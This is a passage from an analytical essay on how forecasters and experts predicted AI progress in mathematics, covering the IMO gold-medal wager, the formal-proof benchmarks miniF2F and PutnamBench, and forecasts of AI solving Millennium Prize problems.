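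The gold-level results of July 2025 did not count because neither company had released its system. If they had counted, they would have fallen at roughly the 30th percentile of that forecast, which is no surprise. The question remained open on Metaculus after the results, with 296 forecasters and a median of 15 August 2026. That median is for a different event from the first AI gold, one that most people would expect to come later, so treating it as a forecast of the first gold would wrongly suggest that the forecasters were off by a year.

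### Falling prices in the spring of 2025

Earlier in 2025, Manifold traders priced the wager's market at 82%. The price was 69% in late May, beside the smaller Manifold market *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, and 58% in early June, according to Manifold. Shortly before the contest, it was 45%.

The rules may explain some of this fall. Yudkowsky's phrase about the end of 2025 had left open whether a system could attempt the July paper later in the year. Before the contest, Christiano announced a plan to use a narrower reading, under which the developers had to finish the system before 15 July and the system had to keep to the time limits. Christiano also planned to give no credit for partial solutions.

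A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, covered only the 2025 contest and had always required a result within a month. Its price also fell, from 77% in the spring to 52% in late May and 45% in early June. This fall apparently happened because traders had become less confident in the AI systems themselves, rather than because of a change in the rules.

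Some of them explained their doubts in the comments. In March, researchers had given the leading language models the problems of the USAMO, a contest that helps select the American olympiad team, and the models had scored less than 5%. Developers had trained these models largely on problems with short answers, and the models took shortcuts when they had to write a proof. Within two weeks, a newer model, Gemini 2.5, scored about 25%, but one trader suspected that it did better because solutions had since appeared online. Others thought that AlphaProof had been lucky with the algebra in 2024, that it could not do combinatorics, and that it was too slow.

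Metaculus users were a little less confident than the traders had been in the winter. Just before the contest, their median date for gold by a publicly available language model was 10 January 2026, shown alongside the question *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The systems that succeeded in July were not publicly available, so this forecast did not fail either.

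People inside OpenAI were also unsure. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researcher Alex Wei recalled being asked, during a first week at the company, when a model would win olympiad gold. Wei had thought it "really unlikely in 2025". Wei went on to lead the work that achieved it, with a core team of three and a final push of about two months. Noam Brown, another member of the team, recalled trying to arrange a bet on gold about two months before the contest. A colleague thought there was really no chance and would have accepted two-to-one odds against the model, which implies a probability below one third. (The colleague declined the bet because betting against the team seemed bad for morale.)

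People gave these recollections after a success, and they tend to exaggerate such stories in retelling them. Still, the recollections suggest that access to unreleased models did not make the outcome obvious, even to people who worked close to the project. The colleague's estimate was lower than the probability on Manifold.

Burnham published a more detailed forecast before the contest, giving a 70% chance that AlphaProof's result would be gold if Google released one. Burnham expected less of general-purpose language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and a 5% chance that one would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a clearly creative solution to any problem.

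### Gold, and how the wager ended

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed. Both companies used experimental language models that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Each earned 35 out of 42 points, which was the gold threshold.

The price of the wager's market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Christiano then confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and the market paid out.

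Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem turned out better. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and no AI system solved it. Language models had nonetheless done more than Christiano expected. In the comments before the contest, Christiano had said the 8% forecast was most likely to fail if a theorem prover solved machine-friendly problems in a year with a gold threshold of 28 or less. The silver-level result of 2024 came close to this, but it was general-purpose models that reached gold, in a year with an unusually high threshold. Even before the contest, Christiano judged that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what they had expected.

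### Burnham's objection

In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argued that people had made too much of the medal, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was far harder than anything they had solved. The contest had no problem in between that could have shown whether the new models had new abilities.

The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen rated the first five problems at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. An olympiad paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other paper since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had been rated as high as 50.

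Burnham compared this with what AI had done before July. In May, Google had announced that Deep Think, a version of Gemini, had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which was rated 40. Even a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 and came close on two others when the testing site MathArena gave it four attempts. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 drafts and chose one by judging them in a knockout, so this took a lot of test-time compute but not a new model.

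Burnham also read the proofs. Most of the five problems can be solved by trying the obvious approach and working carefully. Problem 1 was the easiest of the five for people but in some ways the hardest for the models. It concerns lines covering a triangular array of points, and a person who pictures the triangle can reduce it to a small case in a sentence. No public model that MathArena tested could solve it, and the two experimental models solved it with paragraphs of algebra.

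Burnham accepted that it was impressive for all five proofs to be free of logical gaps, since the models had one submission per problem and no program could check a proof written in English. Burnham regarded this as a gain in reliability.

The ratings are one coach's judgement of how hard problems are for people, and problem 1 shows that they can be misleading for machines. Solving a problem rated 30 once is also different from solving five problems in a row under contest conditions. Even so, the comparison with May is convincing, so the medal is poor evidence of a leap in ability between May and July 2025.

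When forecasters made their predictions in 2022, however, the best AI systems were far from solving a problem rated 30. If by May 2025 AI systems could already do most of what a gold medal required, they gained the ability slightly earlier than the medal date implies, and the 2022 forecasters underestimated progress by slightly more.

Burnham's own forecast was also wrong on one point. Both language models solved problem 3, an outcome Burnham had given at most a 5% chance. Burnham knew that medals were "a fickle metric", but relied on another fickle metric by using the problem's position to judge its difficulty. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest, but in 2025 it was of medium difficulty.

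### What a noisy threshold can reveal

The best AI scores from three successive years show how much changes in the gold threshold can matter. The best score in 2026 came from the Chinese company RedNote, whose model solved all six problems, as Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

| Year | Best AI score | Gold threshold | Margin |
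|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 (without the time limit) | 29 | −1 |
| 2025 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 2026 | 42 | 29 | +13 |

The scores rose by one problem a year, but the margin barely changed between 2024 and 2025 and then increased sharply. If both models had scored one point lower in 2025, Christiano would have won the wager, even though the models' ability would have been almost exactly the same.

So the medal alone is limited evidence about Christiano's judgement, though it does favour higher forecasts over lower ones. The traders of early 2022, at 40%, gave gold five times the probability that Christiano did and seventeen times the probability that the superforecasters did. The second ratio is hard to attribute to luck, although it still rests on a single outcome.

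Noise also gave forecasters a reason to assign a higher probability to an early gold. Christiano estimated that a system that could solve only the machine-friendly kinds of problem would score enough points for gold in 10% to 20% of years. If such a system entered two contests, its chance of at least one gold would be 19% to 36%, assuming the two sets of problems were independent. A forecaster who in 2022 gave such a system a 50% chance of existing in time for two contests should therefore have put the probability of gold at about 10% to 18%, before adding anything for better systems. A forecaster who said 2.3% must have given such a system a chance of about 6% to 12%, or overlooked this route to gold.

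We can check this without relying on the threshold. By July 2024 Google DeepMind had a system of roughly that kind, although it was too slow for contest conditions. The superforecasters' low figure for gold therefore probably rested on a belief about the underlying technology that was already wrong a year before anyone won a medal. Christiano's 8% doesn't require that belief. It is consistent with thinking that capable provers were fairly likely but would need a favourable set of problems to win gold.

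The noise could have moved the first gold about a year earlier or later, but not much more. An AI system's perfect score in 2026 would have won gold whatever the threshold. A one-year delay would have made the superforecasters' forecast accurate only if they had given 2026 far more probability than all earlier years combined.

A perfect score is a less noisy target than gold because it doesn't depend on the contestants' results. On Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad*, traders gave a 62% chance that an AI system would achieve one in 2026, and a commenter said the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year.

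## Expectations for formal proof benchmarks

Hundreds of people forecast when an AI system would win olympiad gold, but hardly anyone predicted scores on miniF2F or PutnamBench, two of the main benchmarks of formal proof. Scores on both rose very quickly, and the PutnamBench record went from one problem to all 672 in 25 months. With so few recorded forecasts, nobody can calculate how wrong people were, so these benchmarks are weaker evidence of systematic underestimation than MATH is.

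### What a formal score measures

A proof in the formal language Lean consists mostly of tactics, commands that carry out a step or call a program to finish routine algebra. If one step fails, the whole proof scores nothing, so a model can't earn credit with a lucky guess, as it can on MATH.

One miniF2F problem is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. Lean has a tactic for inequalities like this, but here it fails without a hint. GPT-f, the OpenAI model that Zheng and colleagues tested, supplied the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative, and the tactic then completed the proof.

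Lean's own automation accounts for part of any score. Zheng and colleagues ran a program with no language model that worked through a fixed list of 17 tactics. It proved 18.0% of the test problems, compared with GPT-f's 24.6% on a single attempt. The automation also makes formal scores hard to compare with informal ones. GPT-3 answered 6.0% of the algebra problems in MATH, while the smaller GPT-f proved 51.4% of the algebra problems that miniF2F takes from MATH. Even someone who followed MATH closely could not have worked out a formal score from its results.

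### miniF2F since 2021

The miniF2F benchmark has 488 problems, half for developing systems and half for testing them. Of the 244 test problems, 130 come from MATH and 20 from the IMO. All scores below are for the test half.

The first systems searched for a proof one step at a time. The model suggested several tactics, Lean ran them, and the system chose a promising position to continue from. In February 2022, Polu, Han and colleagues reached 36.6% with 64 searches per problem by repeatedly training a model on proofs it had already found (*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*). Three months later, the system in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* reached 41.0% with the same number of searches.

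The model in *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) instead wrote a whole proof at once and started again if Lean rejected it. Scores for systems of this kind are easier to compare because each attempt is one complete proof. The earlier scores in the table come from the developers' own papers, and the later ones come from *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026).

| System | Date | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
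| DeepSeek-Prover | May 2024 | – | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 50.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 84.6% (smaller version) | 92.2% (larger version) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 86.1% (smaller version) | – |

The larger Pythagoras-Prover reached 93.0% with 2,048 attempts, leaving 17 test problems unsolved. The figures for 2025 and 2026 cover only openly released models, so a private system may have come close to the maximum score sooner.

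### PutnamBench since 2024

Initial scores on PutnamBench were much lower. When Tsoukalas and colleagues released it, systems had proved only one of its problems in Lean, and that problem was among the easiest in the competition's history. It requires one clever substitution, after which Lean's automation finishes the proof.

| Date | System with the best Lean score | Problems proved | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
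| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| March 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts |
| July 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 of 657 | 1,024 attempts |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | no comparable figure |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | about $54 per solved problem |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | about $68 per solved problem |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | about $74 per solved problem |

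The Hilbert result appears in Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a collection of published scores. Aleph's developer, Logical Intelligence, reported the Aleph results. The benchmark was effectively saturated by January 2026, although the last four problems took Aleph more than seven months.

Models may have seen English solutions to old Putnam problems during training, which could inflate these scores. The problems in the December 2025 competition were new, so models could not have memorised their solutions. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company's prover received the problems as the exam began and proved all 12 in Lean, eight of them within the exam time.

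### Scored forecasts and remarks

Metaculus does not appear to have asked about either benchmark, whereas 76 forecasters answered Barnett's question about MATH. In Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4*, traders estimated how long it would take, once a model had reached 95% on miniF2F and two other benchmarks, for an AI to be a first author of a mathematics paper. They expected a gap of 37 months, which does not show when they expected a model to reach 95%.

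The Manifold market *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025), which concerns PutnamBench, gives almost equal probability to each of eight two-year periods from 2025 to 2040, with 13% on 2025–2026. Its headline date is October 2028, though the mean year implied by those probabilities is around 2032. Traders had staked only 160 units of play money, so the even spread probably reflects a lack of interest more than considered forecasts.

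The market also requires a single model to score 95% in Lean and two other proof languages, Isabelle and Coq. The market's description cites a July 2025 record of 7.2%, and Aleph passed 95% in Lean within about six months of that record. This does not settle the market's question, and even a correct answer would be weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Researchers also expressed expectations without giving dates or probabilities. In 2022, Polu and colleagues wrote that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps and were "still very far from being competitive with the brightest students". This was an accurate description of their own models. They also suggested that continuous self-improvement might only require generating enough formal statements of varied difficulty. Two years later, *DeepSeek-Prover* trained a model on about eight million generated examples,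 with good results.

 

Tsoukalas and colleagues said at a 2024 conference that progress on PutnamBench would require "significant breakthroughs" in inventing lemmas (intermediate results) and in using existing libraries of formal mathematics. They gave no date, so the remark cannot be scored, but it was partly right, since Aleph's proofs contain about 18 lemmas and theorems on average.

In March 2025, George Tsoukalas made a more specific prediction in Tsoukalas and colleagues' discussion thread about the benchmark. Tsoukalas expected that an agent that let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly revise its proofs could take first place, which then required solving nine problems. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* later reported that general coding agents proved 213 problems with the best set-up. This did not directly test the prediction, but it suggests that the approach was sound and the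 prediction was modest.

Some descriptions lagged behind the results. In August 2025, the review *Thinking Machines* (2025) still called miniF2F a useful stress test on the grounds that models could not consistently solve its more complex problems, although DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already reached 88.9% on the benchmark.

These remarks are weak evidence of underestimation, since people who introduce a benchmark have a reason to stress how hard it is. The MATH forecasts, by contrast, were made before the results came in and included dates, medians and intervals.

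### Comparing attempt budgets

Developers usually report pass@k, the share of problems that a system proves at least once in k attempts. If the system has probability pᵢ of proving problem i on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected pass@k over N problems is

(1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

If a system proves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 47% chance of proving it within 64 attempts. If it proves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6% within 64 attempts and 56% within 8,192. The benefit of a larger budget of attempts therefore depends on how many problems of each kind the benchmark contains, and no general formula converts a score at one budget into a score at another.

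*DeepSeek-Prover* shows how much the number of attempts can affect a score. The model proved 30.0% of miniF2F with one attempt, 46.3% with 64 and 50.0% with 65,536. Most of the gain came within the first 64 attempts.

Jason Rute, who worked on a prover called Graph2Tac, said in the PutnamBench thread that Graph2Tac's pass rate had grown roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed. Rute wanted developers to plot scores against computing effort and compare the slopes. Will Sawin replied that such a trend must eventually level off, since no system can prove more than 100% of the problems, and that one system's curve may cross another's. Sawin preferred to compare systems at equal computing effort.

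Equal budgets are hard to arrange because an "attempt" has meant different things. For Polu and colleagues, 64 attempts meant 64 searches with up to 4,096 suggested tactics each, or up to 262,144 in all. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, 64 attempts meant 64 complete proofs. Later agents may call a model thousands of times within one attempt. In *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos* (Xue, 2026), Rute noted that Hilbert and Aleph use similar methods at similarly high cost but report vastly different numbers of attempts (k).

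Comparing costs is rougher but more useful. In March 2025, Tsoukalas spent about $20 to give OpenAI's o3-mini one attempt at each PutnamBench problem, and it proved none. Aleph's complete set of proofs cost $49,714, about 2,500 times as much.

Benchmark scores can depend heavily on the budget. With 32 attempts per problem, Pythagoras-Prover proved only 48 PutnamBench problems in June 2026, five months after Aleph had proved 668. Forecasts of the best score usually set no limit on spending, so forecasters would have had to predict how much developers would spend as well as how good their models would become.

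### Why the trend was hard to extrapolate

On miniF2F, an extrapolated forecast depended heavily on which years a forecaster used. The record was 41.0% in May 2022, and two years later DeepSeek-Prover reached 50.0% with its largest budget. Extending that pace gives about 55% for the middle of 2025, far below the actual result. Extending the pace between September 2021 and May 2022 gives 90% by about February 2025, which is much closer. But part of that early rise came from increasing the number of searches from eight to 64, which made it a doubtful basis for extrapolation.

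Forecasters had even less data for PutnamBench. Its record rose from one problem in July 2024 to eight in March 2025. A straight line through those points would take another 60 years to reach all 657 problems. If the record instead kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach 657 around the end of July 2026. If the first systems had proved two problems rather than one, the doubling method would have given April 2027. The forecast should therefore have a very wide interval, since one easy problem can move it by eight months.

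The first scores also came from few systems. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two provers in Lean, but not AlphaProof, which proved three olympiad problems in the same month. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* later listed AlphaProof at 56.1%. The 2024 version might have scored lower but would almost certainly have proved more than one problem. The published record understated what existing systems could do, as it had with davinci-002 on MATH.

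Faulty problem statements also distorted the scores. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half of miniF2F's problems. When AI systems had to translate each problem into Lean before proving it, the best accuracy was 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on the researchers' corrected version.

One early formal statement in PutnamBench defined the area of every triangle as zero. Aleph corrected 28 statements, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the changes. Some errors make a problem easier, while others make it impossible to prove because the statement is false. A forecaster cannot know the highest achievable score until someone finds these errors.

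The change in method was the largest complication for forecasters. Searching for a proof step by step becomes difficult when the proof is long, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. Writing the whole proof at once lets a model plan further ahead, but one mistake can ruin the attempt. The system in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) combined the two approaches by keeping the part of a proof before the first error and continuing from there. With up to 204,800 model calls per problem, it solved 63.5% of the problems in miniF2F.

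Splitting a theorem into lemmas helps more. Suppose a proof needs 18 lemmas and a model has a 50% chance of proving each one per attempt. If the attempts are independent, fewer than one in 250,000 attempts at the whole proof will succeed. If the model can save each finished lemma and retry only the others, it needs about 36 lemma attempts on average. The system still has to find suitable lemmas, which may be the hardest part.

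Hilbert used this approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2025, an experimental version of that model had proved three PutnamBench problems with one attempt at each. Six months later, Hilbert proved 462. The choice of model also mattered, since Hilbert proved only 88 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Single-attempt scores were little help in predicting the jump, although Tsoukalas's prediction in March shows that a specialist could anticipate its possible source.

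## Research mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to solve open research problems than benchmark and olympiad problems, whose solutions are already known. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated that AI would first solve a famous open problem in about thirty years. OpenAI announced such a solution 21 months later.

Many of the forecasts concern the Millennium Prize problems. In 2000 the financier Landon Clay set aside $1 million for the solution of each of seven hard problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). At the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The list is a fair test because it is too old for anyone to have chosen the problems to suit AI.

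### The 2024 survey and the early Metaculus forecasts

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

In earlier editions of the survey, respondents gave three year-probability pairs for each milestone. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. If the 2024 edition used the same method, a different curve might have moved the date by some years, but hardly by 28.

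The median of 2054 also doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to the next few years. If they thought a solution was equally likely in every year until one arrived, they gave it about a 4% chance of coming within 21 months. If they expected the chance to grow as AI improved, the figure was lower. Giving a 4% chance to something that then happened is a bad miss, but a less extreme one than "28 years early" suggests.

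Metaculus users came closer. In late 2024, 225 of them put a 40% chance on Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Around the start of 2025, 182 users put a 58% chance on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which also counted solutions found without AI. Multiplying these gives roughly 23% for an AI solution before 2028, compared with about 7% at the survey's implied rate. This estimate is rough, because different people answered the two questions, and AI was more likely to be first if the next solution came late. Users also gave only a 0.8% chance of an AI solution before July 2025 on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, and no AI system solved one by then.

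Forecasts on a smaller Metaculus question moved in the wrong direction. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium problem by itself and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In January 2025 the median date was December 2033. By June 2026, after the olympiad gold medals and a run of stronger results, the median had moved two years later, to December 2035, and the probability of a date before 2030 had dropped from 39% to 27%. Only 17 people had forecast by then, three more than in January 2025, so the change is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

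### Benjamin Todd's FrontierMath forecast

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, and the panel also includes 60 superforecasters. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, joined the panel in August.

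Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most other forecasters expected less. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025, a year before Todd expected 32%, and 94% by September 2026.

Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 may account for part of the later rise, but not for the score of 40%, which came before them and was already above the forecast. (Respondents to a survey that asked only about 2025 did much better on FrontierMath, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes.)

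Todd also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type open problem by December 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". Part of this error followed from the first, because Todd had not expected FrontierMath to saturate so quickly. Todd had also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. This account is more useful than the survey's because it identifies the mistaken belief.

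### The panel's forecasts for the Millennium problems

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and all three groups gave similar figures.

The table compares the experts' forecasts with those of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helps run the panel and published the reasoning behind his forecasts. The last column is a base rate, meaning a forecast based on how often conjectures have been resolved in the past. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated that half are resolved within about 100 years. The column applies that rate to the six open Millennium problems from September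 2025 to the end of each year.

| By the end of | Experts' median | Middle half of experts | Mayland | Base rate for any solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 2% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% | 47% |

The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 almost match the base rate, which assumes that mathematics continues at its historical pace. The same rate predicts 1.1 solutions among the seven original problems between 2000 and 2025, and there was one.

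This match may be partly coincidental. AI Impacts warns of several biases in its data, and Clay's problems may be harder than the average conjecture on Wikipedia. The base rate counts solutions found without AI and ignores the time official acceptance takes. The experts had to allow for both, so they must have expected AI to speed up mathematics somewhat. Even so, their 2030 figure on its own looks no different from a forecast made in 1990.

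A tenth of the experts gave at least 95% for 2040, and another tenth gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts tended to cite the olympiad gold medals, rising FrontierMath scores and the fact that a computer can check mathematics. Those with low forecasts thought olympiad problems were a different kind of task, one that a gifted student can finish in an afternoon with known techniques. Several said AI would need "entirely new architectures". One specialist wrote that current systems could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

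### How Dan Mayland reached 2%, 40% and 80%

In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland started with the wording of the question. AI "substantially assists" if five mathematicians who specialise in the problem agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made that contribution without AI. Mayland allowed for the possibility that some judges might read this loosely.

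The definition of "solved" mattered more, because on the panel's question a problem counts as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute requires that a qualifying outlet published the solution at least two years earlier and that mathematicians generally accept it. To meet that requirement by the end of 2027, somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, about four months after the panel started forecasting. Mayland therefore gave a 2% probability that the question would resolve positively by the end of 2027.

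Mayland looked for a base rate for the later dates. One solution since 2000 implies a rate of one every 25 years, but Mayland rejected this because the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822 and the P versus NP question from 1971. Mayland took the problems' average age to be about a century and concluded that progress had not been rapid. AI benchmarks were harder to use. The research-level problems in FrontierMath seemed more relevant than the olympiad, but Mayland said it was unclear how much a forecaster could learn from either about problems that require years of thought.

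Mayland also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The difficulty people have had with the Millennium problems might therefore be a poor guide to how hard the problems are for AI.

A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. In January 2025 Hassabis said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype or a serious estimate from someone with inside knowledge, and leaned towards the latter. The chance of very powerful AI by 2040 then helped raise the last forecast to 80%.

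Finally, Mayland imagined that the forecast had been wrong and considered why. Mayland might have trusted AI hype too much or overestimated how hard the problems were for machines. Mayland thought the second error more likely.

For 2030, the superforecasters' median was 20.5% and the experts' was 20.4%, about half of Mayland's figure. Mayland suggested that others had not seen the Hassabis remark or had given more weight to the institute's rules. LEAP's summary of the experts' reasons supports both explanations. Experts with high forecasts often cited the remark as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed it as corporate talk, and many of them also pointed to the two-year rule.

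The year and a half that Hassabis gave in January 2025 ended in July 2026. OpenAI, a rival company, was the first to announce a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, so Hassabis had the right problem and was about two months too early. One good prediction is weak evidence that forecasters should trust company leaders in general, but those who ignored this one had little other evidence that was as specific.

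### A correct forecast of the rule

OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents on the problem for 88 hours, which cost at least $10 million in computing and electricity. Daily Baltic reports that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts in the subject.

Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will almost certainly still score well. Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so the institute cannot accept this solution before the deadline. If the question resolves negatively, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for an expert who gave the median forecast of 10%.

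If the question had been whether AI would find a solution by the end of 2027, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81. Mayland's 2% would have been a very poor forecast and the worse of the two. But Mayland never offered 2% as an estimate of what AI could do. Mayland also gave 40% for 2030, and under the two-year rule, a solution has to be out by the end of 2028 to count in 2030. Mayland must therefore have thought there was at least a 40% chance of an AI-assisted solution within about three and a third years.

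The 2030 question could also resolve negatively, even though the problem was solved in 2026. The institute took seven years to confirm that Grigori Perelman had met the prize conditions for the Poincaré conjecture, and the same delay would last until 2033. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that a decision on a later AI-assisted proof is still pending, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

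Because of the rule, the panel's low figures for 2027 and 2030 are poor evidence that the experts underestimated AI. An expert who was sure that AI would solve a problem in 2027 could reasonably have given a low probability for both dates. Mayland warned that a badly defined question can leave a hundred people forecasting a hundred different things. Some of the panel seem to have allowed for the rule while others overlooked it.

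The 2040 forecast is more informative, since a delay of a few years matters less over such a long period. A straight line between the experts' medians for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in the middle of 2038. Subtracting the two-year minimum puts the expected solution in 2036, and subtracting Perelman's seven years puts it in 2031. The actual solution came in September 2026. By this estimate, the typical expert's forecast was five to ten years too late, a large error given that it was made only a year before the event.

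The experts' written reasons support the same conclusion. An expert who said that AI needed a new architecture before it could do creative mathematics was making a claim about ability, and the prize rules don't affect whether that claim was right.

### OpenAI's results of 6 October

The first solved problem, which took a very expensive effort, does not seem to have been an exception. Four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased model wrote the papers, and that in almost every case the company used a single agent and a single prompt.

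*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release in detail. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and said it had settled special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% and made progress on roughly another 3%. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the 372. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

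*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science and combinatorics papers, notes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems. But even if half of the unformalised results failed, more than 250 would remain.

The cost had also fallen. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same as the successful ones, the total is $1,100 to $11,000 per result, compared with at least $10 million for Navier–Stokes. A few results, including the most celebrated one, on the Riemann hypothesis, took much more computing than the rest.

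The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and the places where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from the zeros whose locations are already known exactly, all of them have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the real part of these zeros is always exactly ½. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above ⅞. The zeros are symmetric about ½, so it is never below ⅛ either, and the theorem excludes a quarter of the strip between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region along the strip's edges, whose width shrinks towards zero farther along the strip.

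The theorem is still much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. However, the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the full hypothesis.

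Few formal forecasts can be compared with the October release, because hardly anyone had thought to ask how many open problems AI would solve at once. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted something like it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, called it "pure fantasy".

Mathematicians' reactions show how much the results surprised specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote of having considered the zeta function result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique, used in Sauer's paper with Sabine Braun, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. Such reactions are weaker evidence than forecasts because people who weren't surprised had less reason to write in.

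Sauer's example is also relevant to the panel's low forecasts. The specialist on the panel had said that AI could only apply known techniques. In at least these two cases, the model applied a known technique and solved problems that people had not. That description of AI may have been fairly accurate, and the mistake may have been to assume that applying known techniques could lead only to easy results.

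In March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

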